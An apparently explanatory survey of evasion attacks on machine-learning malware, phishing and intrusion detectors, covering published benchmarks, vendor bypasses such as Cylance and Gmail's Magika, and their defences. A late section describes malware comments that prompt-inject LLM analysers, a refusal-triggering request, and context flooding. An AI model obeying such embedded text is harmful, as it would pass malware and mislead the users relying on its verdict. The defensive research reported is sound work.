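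A standard tree model trained on the first year of files detected 94.5% of the malware from the following 12 weeks at a 1% false-positive rate. Joyce and colleagues also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal had detected at first. Nobody altered these files for an experiment, and their makers may or may not have designed them to evade learned models, so the set tests classifiers on malware that is hard to detect in general.

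The models did badly on the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1. The model trained on all formats scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.57 on the challenge set.

Part of that fall comes from the test's smaller share of malware rather than from evasion. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, but only about 2% of the challenge test files were, and this measure drops when malware is rare. A fairer comparison is a third test, which mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 samples from malware families missing from the training data. The model scored 0.90 on it, even though malware was rarer still. The challenge files are therefore much harder to detect than malware that is only from an unfamiliar family.

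In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five published attack programs, including GAMMA and MAB-Malware, on tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs. If several attacks altered the same program, the researchers generally kept the version with the lowest score from the 2018 EMBER model, with some preference for smaller files.

| Source files | Detected by the 2018 model before alteration | Of those, passed after alteration |
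|---|---|---|
| Labelled by malware family | 18,750 of 44,607 (42%) | 18,441 (98.4%) |
| Labelled by malware type | 25,204 of 34,327 (73%) | 23,239 (92.2%) |

The evasion rates are very high, but the target was a weak model that missed more than half of the first group even before anyone altered a file. The attacker could also use several attacks per program, and three of the six configurations searched directly against this model.

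The EMBER2024 model detected 97.6% of the original files in the first group. When Košťál and Jureček ran attack programs against it, few succeeded, and they concluded that none of the attacks could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. This is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't show that the newer model is secure, because researchers had designed the attacks for its predecessor and most were years older than the new model.

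In another experiment by Košťál and Jureček, newer training data alone gave much less protection. They trained an EMBER-type model on harmless files and the unaltered files labelled by type. It detected 97.5% of ordinary malware in the test set but missed 72.9% of the altered samples, although the attacks had never queried it. A model trained on the files labelled by family missed only 26.1% of the altered samples, but it was too specialised to be useful and detected just 27.5% of the malware in the other group. The data still contained a few faulty altered files at this point, which they think had little effect.

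Some alterations backfired, as blind changes to network traffic did. In the first group, the 2018 model flagged 3,001 programs only after they were altered. Pesidious, an attack program that had searched for alterations using a different classifier, produced all but one of these.

### Android apps and PDF files

The Android attack described earlier used the classifier's weights to choose which code to transplant from harmless apps. Query-based attacks do not use the weights. He et al. observe that these attacks have only inserted harmless features, and suggest that also changing the malicious ones could make evasion easier.

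In the seven-feature classifier from the earlier example, evasion takes fewer additions if the attacker can also remove a malicious feature. A program with all three malicious features scored 2.5, and the attacker had to add all four harmless features to get the score below 0. If the attacker can rewrite the code behind the malicious feature with weight 1.5 so that the feature mapping no longer records it, the score falls to 1.0. Adding just the two harmless features with weights of −0.9 and −0.8 then brings it to −0.7. Rewriting code is harder than adding code that never runs, because the rewritten code still has to do its job, while code that never runs cannot break anything.

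He and colleagues also report that recent attacks have broken features based on function calls, which the designers of many defences had assumed were robust. On the 256 Android apps in the EMBER2024 challenge set, a model trained only on apps scored 0.24, while the model trained on all six formats scored 0.76. Both models use only general properties such as byte frequencies and text strings, not an app's permissions or components.

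In 2016, Xu and colleagues introduced EvadeML, an early automated search for PDF files. It uses a genetic algorithm and treats each PDF as a tree of objects. According to Song and colleagues, it deletes, inserts or replaces objects but, unlike GAMMA, does not combine two versions. When a version succeeds, EvadeML saves the sequence of changes with their content and tries it on the next file.

EvadeML can delete the objects that made a file look malicious, whereas the gradient attack on PDF files could only add keywords. Deletion can break the file, so a low score alone does not show that the attack succeeded.

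### Changing what a program does when it runs

Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that GAMMA does not work against a detector that runs the program, because the added content never runs. Such a detector typically places the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the program's calls to Windows functions, and passes the sequence of calls to a neural network. To evade the detector, the attacker has to change the program's behaviour without losing the harmful part.

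A trace of behaviour is harder to control than a file because the attacker does not write it directly. The program produces it, and the result depends on the machine's state, the network, the timing of parallel tasks and any delays the malware's author built in. Suppose the attacker inserts a harmless call just before the program sends data. If the connection fails during the sandbox run, the program sends nothing and never makes the extra call, so the detector classifies a trace that the attacker did not plan for.

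*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that only adds calls, because removing one could break the malware. It uses an adapted form of the fast gradient sign method to find the position where an extra call would affect the classifier's score most, then chooses the permitted call that best follows the gradient. Position matters because no call is suspicious in itself. If a model has learned to treat "read" followed directly by "connect" as a sign of malware, a harmless call between them may lower the score, while the same call at the start of the trace may have no effect.

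In tests on recorded sequences alone, the method needed an average of 27 extra calls to evade one neural network, while an earlier attack needed 202. When additions were limited to 20% of the original length, the method succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 65% for the earlier attack.

Digregorio and colleagues then modified the programs themselves and ran them again. They tried two ways of handling differences between runs, both of which start by running the original program five times. The simpler method bases its additions on the longest recorded sequence and keeps lowering the score after that sequence passes, so that small differences between runs matter less. The other starts with the most suspicious sequence, finds additions that work, applies them to the other sequences wherever the same calls occur, and repeats this until every sequence passes.

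The table shows the share of runs that evaded the detector after modification when the attacker knew the model. For some programs, the attacker had only about six to nine different calls that were safe to add and visible to the detector.

| Limit on added calls | Different calls available | Planned on the longest sequence | Planned on all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 6 to 9 | 72 of 73 (99%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
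| 5% | Any number | 249 of 416 (60%) | 629 of 723 (87%) |
| 20% | Any number | 455 of 800 (57%) | 837 of 1,120 (75%) |
| 120% | Any number | 806 of 1,414 (57%) | 1,018 of 1,571 (65%) |

The success rate of "up to 99%" that Digregorio and colleagues report is the highest result in this table, and it covers only about 15 programs, each run five times. The white-box attack generally evaded detection in between a little over half and nine-tenths of runs, depending on the conditions. Programs with more calls available were harder to disguise, which Digregorio and colleagues attribute to greater variation between runs. Basing the plan on all the sequences helped most with those programs.

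Digregorio and colleagues also tested the modified programs on a second detector. The attacker knew only that it read sequences of calls. It also read the arguments of those calls, which the attack had not optimised. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. But at the 0.1% false-positive rate its designers recommend, this detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware, so the researchers had to loosen it until it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs. The result shows that the modifications can transfer between models, but nobody would deploy a detector with those settings.

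### What static and dynamic evasion cost

Each query to a dynamic detector takes much longer than a query to a static one. Ponte and colleagues found that extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds per file, while running a program in an emulator, software that imitates Windows, took 8.1 seconds. At those speeds, 500 queries would take about two minutes for the static features and over an hour for the emulator. Tarallo used full virtual machines and allowed each run up to five minutes, so five runs before the attack and five after it could take up to 50 minutes of machine time per program.

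Tarallo avoids most of this waiting because it computes its additions on recorded sequences and does not query a running detector. But the attacker needs a suitable model to compute gradients on, and has to insert working code into a compiled program without disturbing it. GAMMA requires neither, but its additions are large. In Košťál and Jureček's second group of programs, it increased the average file size by more than 1,000%.

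Ponte and colleagues know of stable public software for static attacks but of none for dynamic attacks. Some published dynamic attacks have no public code, others alter only lists of features, and others, including Tarallo, depend on the Cuckoo sandbox, which its developers stopped maintaining in 2021. This shortage of tools makes dynamic detectors harder to test, so the small number of published successful attacks is weak evidence that these detectors are robust.

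### Whether the altered malware still works

*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) separates three outcomes that a single evasion rate can hide. An altered file may follow the format's rules but fail to run, it may run but no longer do its harm, or it may keep all of its malicious functions, the only outcome that counts as an attack.

The studies of Windows malware differ widely in how thoroughly they check that modified files still work as before. Demetrio and colleagues argue that GAMMA cannot change a program's behaviour because the content it adds never runs. This holds if the software that edits the file makes no mistakes. Song and colleagues tested that assumption for Gym-malware, which also used changes meant to be safe, and found that more than 60% of its files failed to run or behaved differently after a single change. Song and colleagues reduced the figure to under 4% by rewriting most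 of the changes more carefully, for example by checking that the header had room for another entry before adding a section.

If each change independently had a 4% chance of damaging a file, five changes would damage about 18% of files. This is a practical reason for MAB-Malware to remove unnecessary changes. MAB-Malware also checks the finished file and starts again if the file's behaviour has changed.

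Košťál and Jureček did not test whether their altered programs still worked. Their rates of 98.4% and 92.2% therefore count files that the model classified as benign, and an unknown share of those files may no longer work. They did remove some obvious failures from the final dataset. Pesidious had returned the same output for many different inputs, 332 times in one group and 2,143 times in the other, and one file cannot preserve the functions of several different programs. In another 502 cases, it had returned the input unchanged.

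Running malware in a sandbox to check its behaviour is slow and can give misleading results. Demetrio and colleagues cite an earlier genetic attack that ran each version in a sandbox and took almost four minutes for 100 queries. Some malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive, so a broken copy looks the same as a working one.

Digregorio and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to check that modified malware still behaves as it did, using programs altered by their attack, Tarallo. They took the calls, with their arguments, that appeared in every run of the original program and checked that each appeared in at least one of five runs of the modified program. By this test, 89% of the modified programs kept their behaviour. They regard that figure as a minimum, because ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the failures. But the test is also lenient, since it ignores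 the order of the calls and doesn't require a call to appear in every modified run.

Košťál and Jureček had to do considerable work to get the attack programs running. Only one of the five, MAB-Malware, ran without modification. The others depended on outdated software or needed new code, and some of them froze, so the researchers split the job into thousands of parts and discarded any part that stalled twice. AMG produced some files larger than a gigabyte. MalwareTotal, the newest, had no public code, so the researchers requested it from the designers, then fixed its bugs, replaced a commercial packing tool that ran only on Windows, and retrained it.

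## Attacks on complete detection products

The attack programs described so far mostly searched for files that would fool a single model. A security product contains several detectors and software that decides which files each detector examines. An attack that fools one model may therefore fail against the product. The product can also miss malware that its best scanner would have recognised.

Suppose a product runs three detectors on every file and blocks the file if any of them flags it. The detectors miss 40%, 50% and 50% of malware. If their misses are independent, the product misses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. An attacker who alters malware so that the first detector always misses it raises that to 25%, so the product still blocks three-quarters of the altered files. It blocks far fewer if the same change also fools the other two detectors.

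Now suppose the product sorts files by type and sends each to one specialised scanner. The PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs, while the scanner for Windows programs catches only 2% of them. If an attacker can misdirect a share r of malicious PDFs to the wrong scanner, the product detects

0.95(1 − r) + 0.02r

of them. When r is 0.9, that is about 11%. The PDF scanner works as well as ever, but most malicious PDFs never reach it.

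### Cylance and the favoured game

In 2019 the security company Cylance sold an anti-virus product called PROTECT that relied mainly on a neural network. The product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but the neural network took precedence, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

Two researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber bought a copy of Cylance's product and worked out how it classified programs. Their report *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a model that turned each program into 7,000 features and reduced them in stages to one score, from −1 for the most malicious programs to 1 for the most harmless. A second mechanism could then overrule the score. It compared the program with a few dozen listed families of programs, and the product treated the program as harmless if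 it was close enough to a family on the safe list. Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had added this list to correct the main model's mistakes.

To use the safe list directly, an attacker would have had to match thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The researchers instead used text from an online game on the list, guessing that the main model had also learned to treat such text as a sign that a program was harmless. Adding the text to malicious programs moved their scores sharply towards harmless. Each piece of text may have only a small effect, but many small effects can add up, as they do in the fast gradient sign method.

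The researchers added the text to 384 malicious files. About 84% then passed as benign, and the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. Adding the text more than once increased the share that passed to 88.5%. The researchers also ran altered programs on virtual machines protected by the product, and it did not stop the programs.

Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that other layers protected memory and controlled scripts and devices. The company added tampering checks to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

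*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that publishes warnings about software flaws, reports that the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's internal tests. At that rate, an attacker needed little effort. The notice states that the fix should stop the published text from working, but that the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for other attacks. This prediction was based mainly on experience with image recognition, but later attacks on the EMBER model and MalConv make it look reasonable.

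The company then commissioned a test from SE Labs, which evaluates security products. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), SE Labs altered several types of malware using the original technique and others, and the updated product caught every variation. The announcement does not include the number of samples. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that the firm could not check the business edition that SE Labs had tested.

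Skylight Cyber's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that the model probably favoured games because it had been raising false alarms on them, so it would be difficult to retrain it to remove the bias without bringing those alarms back. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected a quicker fix, but conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes.

### Kaspersky attacks a model like its own

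The anti-virus company Kaspersky ran a more systematic experiment in 2021. It built a neural network similar to the one in its products and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. Kaspersky set the detection threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, a rate a vendor could accept and far stricter than the 1% common in academic tests. The network detected about 60% of malware at that threshold.

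The features described a program's headers, sections and text strings. The network used a Bloom filter to fit any number of strings into a list of fixed length. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, and each string switches on a few of them. If one string switches on bits 2 and 7 and another bits 7 and 9, then bits 2, 7 and 9 are on. An attacker can easily switch on bit 4 by adding a suitable string. To switch off bit 7, the attacker would have to remove both of the original strings, which the program may need.

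Kaspersky therefore limited the attack to additions. A gradient search with full knowledge of the network got 89% of the detected malware past it. Changing only the strings worked for 80%, and adding sections without changing the strings worked for 73%. The search adjusted features but did not build finished programs. It also switched on single bits without finding strings that would set them, a shortcut that Kaspersky thought made almost no difference.

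The game's text had worked against Cylance on nearly every file, but no single addition worked that well here. Kaspersky averaged the sections that the attack had designed for different files and added the result to every file, but only 17% of the previously detected malware then evaded detection. Using a separate average for each group of similar sections raised this only to between 25% and 30%. An attacker would have to tailor the additions to each file, which takes more work but is easy to automate.

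Attackers can evade a malware classifier even when the model stays on the vendor's servers. Many products compute features on the customer's computer and send only those to the vendor, because sending whole files raises legal problems and takes too much bandwidth. An attacker can then study how the product computes features and scan any number of files to collect verdicts. Kaspersky used this method to train surrogate models with different architectures and training files. Attacks developed on the surrogates fooled the original network about as often as direct attacks, and sometimes more often, though they needed more steps.

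Two attempts to harden the network failed. One trained a second network on the first one's scores, and the other added random sections and strings during training. A third method scored each file several times while randomly disabling parts of the network, since the scores of altered files varied more. It caught half of the altered files but also flagged about 10% of unaltered ones. Kaspersky also described networks built so that additions can only raise the malicious score. These would block this attack, but not one that rewrites the malicious code itself.

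Kaspersky's main defence is that its products do not rely on this network alone. They also analyse behaviour and use detection rules, other models and data from the company's servers, and human analysts examine difficult cases. The argument is sound in principle, because the complete product already catches a good deal of malware that the network misses. But Kaspersky tested the altered malware only against the network, so it did not measure how much the other layers would catch.

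### A detector in three layers

Ponte and colleagues built a Windows malware detector to resemble commercial ones and measured what each of its layers contributes. The detector first compares a program with 236 malware signatures and a list of known Windows files. A tree model then classifies the program by its static features. Finally, a neural network analyzes a report of what the program did in an emulator.

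In the standard version, every program that the first two layers do not flag goes to the emulator. That includes nearly all harmless programs, so the average verdict takes at least four seconds. Faster versions send only doubtful cases. If p is the static model's estimate that a program is malicious, the detector

- passes the program if p ≤ δ,
- blocks it if p ≥ 1 − δ,
- runs it in the emulator otherwise.

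A larger δ saves time but makes evasion easier. Suppose an attacker alters a program so that p falls from 0.4 to 0.03. With δ at 0.003, the program still has to get past the emulator. With δ at 0.037, the highest value that Ponte and colleagues tried, it passes without reaching the behavioural layer.

Researchers altered 700 malicious programs with GAMMA and with simple padding, and counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a program evaded the detector. They tested attackers who knew nothing about the detector, only its signatures, only its static model, or both the signatures and the model. Attacks transferred to the complete detector more often when the attacker knew more.

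Signatures are the oldest technique in the detector, yet in the standard version they stopped about 75% of the attacks designed to fool learned models. They stopped only about 25% once the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, so an attacker may well be able to obtain them. The 75% figure may also overstate their effectiveness, because the signatures date from April 2025 and the malware from 2022, which gave analysts about three years to write patterns for it.

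The standard version was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker. The weakest family of faster versions also saved time by training each layer only on programs that the earlier layers had left undecided. With δ at 0.037, one version in this family caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it would have done well in a conventional test. But its behavioural model was trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

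Attacks that failed could still do some damage. Altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator, so the detector slowed down.

All of these attacks changed the file but not the program's behaviour, and none queried the complete detector. Ponte and colleagues therefore regard their robustness figures as optimistic. Their detector is also a reconstruction from public information, and a commercial product may combine its layers differently.

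### Gmail's file sorter

The weak component in Gmail was Magika, one of the tools that identify an attachment's file type before it is scanned for malware. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika is a neural network that Google has released as open-source software. Google adopted it because it recognised many types more accurately than the older rules did. Its designers had warned that they had not built it to withstand attack.

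Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, examined what an attacker could do with it. Most of the team worked at Google, and Gmail's staff gave permission in advance.

A white-box attack on a commercial product usually requires stealing the model or extracting it from software, but anyone could download the model Gmail used. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the published weights unchanged, and confirmed this by sending a few files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version. An attacker could then compute gradients and test altered files on a private computer, without querying Gmail until the attack was ready.

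Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attack used gradients to find the bytes with the most influence on Magika's output, tried different values for them, kept the best change and repeated. When the attack could alter any byte, five byte changes made Magika misclassify 90% of files. Many of those files would no longer have opened, because file formats reserve certain bytes for identifying the file or describing its structure.

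The researchers then restricted the attack to bytes that a format ignores or allows to vary, such as comments. They tested seven common file types, including PDFs, Office documents and Linux programs. With 13 changed bytes, the attack misled Magika in 90% of cases for every type, and with more changes it always succeeded. Thirteen bytes are nearly 1% of what Magika reads, even though they are a negligible part of a large file.

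The 90% success rate is for misleading Magika, which does not by itself get malware through Gmail. To demonstrate a complete attack, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular anti-virus scanners did not detect, to avoid Gmail's signatures. They also had to mislead the older file-type tools and remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the researchers controlled.

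The missing extension would make the attack less useful. The file still opened as a PDF on one version of Ubuntu Linux, but other computers might not know which program to use, and a recipient might be suspicious. The researchers checked only the demonstration files to confirm that their malicious functions still worked. They showed that this evasion was possible but did not measure how much real malware could have used it.

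### A secret key in front of the model

The obvious remedy is to stop using the published parameters, so that an attacker would have to rely on attacks that transfer from the public model or from surrogates trained on similar files. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways of making Gmail's private model differ from the public one, but a well-equipped attacker could bypass each of them.

| Change | Why it was not enough |
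|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | With 10 changed bytes, attacks designed on one surrogate still worked 35% of the time, and using more surrogates brought success close to white-box levels |
| Use a different network design | Transfer fell, but a varied set of surrogates recovered part of the loss |
| Read bytes from secret positions in the file | With enough surrogates, success rose above 90% |
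| Train on altered files with correct labels | Attacks that changed more bytes than the training examples still worked, and accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with 10-byte changes and below 90% with 15 |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private model's | Attackers could train more models the same way and attack them all together |

The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. Nasr and colleagues used one round of AES, a standard encryption method that repeatedly substitutes, moves and mixes bytes in blocks of 16. Full encryption would make a file look random, and the model could learn nothing from it. With the same key, identical blocks always produce the same output, so a model trained on scrambled files can still learn what a PDF looks like.

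An attacker who practises on a surrogate with the wrong key learns which changes fool that surrogate, but those changes have different effects on the real model's input. Suppose the scrambling replaces each value x with the remainder when (x + k)² is divided by 11, where k is the key. If the attacker changes a 4 to a 5, the scrambled value rises from 5 to 9 with a key of 3 but falls from 1 to 0 with a key of 6.

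Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 surrogate models, each with its own key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes by the model, since changing many bytes at random also makes it misclassify files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

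The improvement is large, but "13 bytes for 90%" describes an attacker who had the exact model, while "50 bytes for 20%" describes one who had to guess. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file, so an attacker need not stop at 50. An attacker who obtained the key, or could send Gmail enough queries, might also succeed. The defence removes the advantage that attackers gained from the public model, and Nasr and colleagues claim no more than that.

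### Instructions aimed at language models

Some security teams have added a large language model, another component not designed for hostile input, to help analyse suspicious files. Software extracts text or code from a file and sends it to the model with a question about whether the file is malicious or what part of it does. Because nothing reliably separates the question from the file's contents, the model may follow a sentence in the file that reads like an instruction, a problem called prompt injection.

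An attacker can put such a sentence in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. This leaves the malware's behaviour unchanged, which is difficult to ensure with most other changes to a program. The attack also needs no gradient or surrogate model.

*AI Evasion*, published by the security company Check Point in June 2025, describes a crude early attempt in which malware contained text meant to make a language model return a false verdict. When Check Point gave the sample to its own analysis system, the model classified the file as malicious and listed the attempted prompt injection among its findings.

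In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, traced the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family carried a short comment telling AI systems that the script was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors, so attackers were copying it from one another. Later families used more elaborate methods.

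The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is far below the evasion rates of many attacks on static classifiers, but adding a comment takes almost no effort. The effect on a complete product depends on how it uses the language model's verdict. If that verdict alone determines the result, about 35% of such files might pass. If an independent scanner that catches 80% of them also has to approve each file, the figure falls to 7%.

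Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect malware text addressed to AI analysis systems, because the text must be readable to influence the model. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a research toolkit with up to 24 kinds of search, including one for such text. This search uses information already extracted from files, so nobody has to download or run the malware.

A search for known phrases has the same limits as any other signature, though, and an attacker can reword a sentence more easily than a program. Legitimate software that uses language models also contains instructions for them, so a broad search could raise false alarms. Since Talos finds its samples by searching for such text, its 84 samples give little idea of how many it missed.

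Fetterman's second recommendation is that an analysis system should treat text inside a file as evidence about the file, and never as an instruction. This does not depend on spotting every phrase. A comment telling an AI system to ignore the code would then count against the program, as it did in Check Point's test. Current models cannot guarantee this separation, so the software around them has to limit what a misled model can decide.

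A detection product that relies on a language model also has to handle cases where the model gives no answer. *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine by a group aligned with Russia. A comment in the script contained a dangerous request of the kind language models refuse. The attackers apparently hoped that the model would stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET does not report that the trick worked. Separately, a malicious software package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can consider at once.

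Either trick would succeed if the product let a file through whenever the analysis ended without a verdict, so neither has to persuade the model that the file is safe. ESET recommends that no single language model be allowed to declare code safe by itself, and that a refusal or an unfinished analysis trigger further checks.

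## Which attackers are realistic

Some of the attacks described so far require only adding a comment to a file. Others require the detector's parameters, a share of its training data or hundreds of queries, which many attackers cannot get. An attacker who could get them may also have an easier way to reach the same goal.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2021) divide what an attacker can know and do into five "powers" over a network intrusion detector. These are access to its training data, knowledge of its features, knowledge of its model, feedback on its verdicts, and how deeply the attacker can manipulate its input. They assume that the attacker already controls at least one machine on the network and wants to stay hidden.

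### Five powers over a network detector

An attacker who can read the training data can train a close copy of the detector. An organisation that builds its own detector usually keeps the data on a restricted machine that an infected workstation cannot reach. A vendor keeps the data on its own network, so the attacker would have to break into the vendor. That would take a lot of work, but it could help the attacker against every customer. Apruzzese and colleagues consider reliable access to training data not very realistic.

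Some knowledge of the features is much easier to get. Most network detectors use similar features, such as durations and byte counts, so an experienced attacker can guess several of them. But the complete list is about as hard to obtain as the model. Even stolen training data might not reveal it, because an organisation may store raw packets and compute the features later.

The detection model runs on one of the best-protected machines in the network, which only a few devices can contact. An intruder who reached that machine might still not find readable code, since commercial products often hide their code and an in-house team may keep the source elsewhere. An intruder with full control of the machine would have little use for an evasion attack, because they could suppress the alerts.

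Getting feedback from the detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues call oracle power, is risky because each query sends unusual traffic into the network, where it may trigger some other defence. If each query has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the attacker has a 90% chance of making 10 queries unnoticed, a 37% chance of making 100, and less than a 1% chance of making 500. Spacing the queries out lowers the risk of each one but can stretch the attack over days or weeks.

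The other obstacle is that alerts go to the network's operators. An attacker can observe verdicts directly only if the system blocks malicious traffic automatically, or if they can read the detector's logs or console, or own a copy of the same product. Automatic blocking is common, but the attacker still needs to know that the NIDS caused the block and that it is configured to block this kind of traffic.

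The last power, depth of manipulation, distinguishes problem-space attacks from feature-space attacks. Anyone who can send packets can attempt a problem-space attack, but a feature-space attack requires control of part of the detector.

The most realistic attacker in this scheme changes real traffic, knows some of the features the detector uses, and has no feedback from the detector or access to its training data. Someone of average skill could carry out such an attack with few resources. Few of the attacks on network detectors published by March 2021 assumed this kind of attacker.

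### Four attackers

The table shows which of the five powers each of four attackers has: an outsider with no network access, an intruder who controls one infected machine, a buyer of the same product, and an insider who administers the detector.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Model | Feedback | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | Some, by guessing | None | Only if the system blocks traffic | Packets sent, but not the replies |
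| Intruder | None | Some, by guessing | None | Whether traffic reaches a server outside | Both ends of some connections |
| Buyer | None | Some, by guessing and testing | Can run it, but may be unable to read it | Unlimited in a laboratory | Same as the outsider or intruder |
| Insider | Can read it if the detector is in-house | All, if in-house | All, if in-house | Alerts and logs | Traffic, and perhaps features |

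The intruder has two advantages over the outsider. If the infected machine sends data to a server the intruder controls, the intruder can see which connections arrive and infer which ones the system blocked. The intruder can also record the machine's ordinary traffic and imitate it, as in the polymorphic blending attack.

An attacker who buys the product has to find out which one the target uses, pay for it, and build a test network that resembles the target's. The attacker still needs a way into the target's actual network. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would go to this trouble.

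The insider's powers depend on who made the detector. When an organisation buys a commercial NIDS, its administrators see alerts but usually cannot inspect the model's parameters or training data. An ordinary employee with no access to the detector has little more power than the intruder. An administrator who wanted to let an attack through could add an exclusion for it in minutes, without any mathematics.

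### Why anti-virus software is easier to practise on

A purchased copy helps an attacker much more against anti-virus software than against a NIDS. A file has the same bytes in the attacker's laboratory as on the victim's computer, so a static model of the same version gives it the same score in both places. The attacker can test hundreds of variants of a file in private and send the victim only the last one. These tests avoid the 1% risk per query in the example above, because they never reach the target's other defences.

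Whether a network anomaly detector flags a flow also depends on the traffic it was trained on. In the workstation example, a flow of 140 kilobytes was 5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose the attacker trains the same product on a laboratory network where flows average 100 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 40. The same flow is then 1 standard deviation above the average. If the flow's duration is normal and the alarm threshold is 4, the flow passes in the laboratory but raises an alarm at the target.

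An attacker can practise more easily on a network classifier if the vendor trains it once and ships the same model to every customer, though each customer may add rules or change the settings. Practice on anti-virus software is not perfectly reliable, because the vendor may update the product between the last test and the attack. The product could also reveal the tests if it sends file features to the vendor. The attacker can prevent this by disconnecting the laboratory from the internet, but then loses the verdicts of any model that runs on the vendor's servers.

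### The case that real attackers guess

At a seminar in July 2022, some participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and a team that included researchers from Meta and Norton looked for evidence to the contrary. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had computed gradients.

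The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose product uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. From the rest, they picked 100 "evasive" pages, which used tricks that phishers have known for decades.

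The phishing-page detector compared a page's appearance with that of well-known brands, so attackers mostly altered logos. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a public record of the case, lists 25 changes to the style of a company's name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. It also reports that other components of the product still identified the pages as phishing.

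This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but the sample could easily have missed sophisticated ones because it contained only pages close to the decision boundary. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page well past the boundary, the detector would have confidently passed it, and nobody would have sent it to an expert.

Disguising a page can also make it less convincing to its victims. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw altered ones, including some of the real pages from July 2022. People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. But three of the researchers' own four disguises fooled people about as often as unaltered pages did, while the fourth, adding typing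 errors, made pages easier to spot. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than most victims.

The second case study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is Facebook's spam filter. The filter has four layers, each combining learned models with other methods. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the filter combines evidence from several layers and does not respond immediately, a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a learned model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small share of malicious activity gets past the filter, and that this takes huge effort.

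The third case was a 2021 contest in which entrants altered phishing pages to get past learned detectors. According to the organiser's account, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), there were ten pages and seven models of increasing difficulty. An altered page had to look exactly the same in a browser, and the model's estimate of the probability that it was phishing had to fall below 0.1. Teams earned one point for each model a page fooled, and ties went to the team with fewer queries. A perfect entry would have earned 70 points with 70 queries.

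| Rank | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

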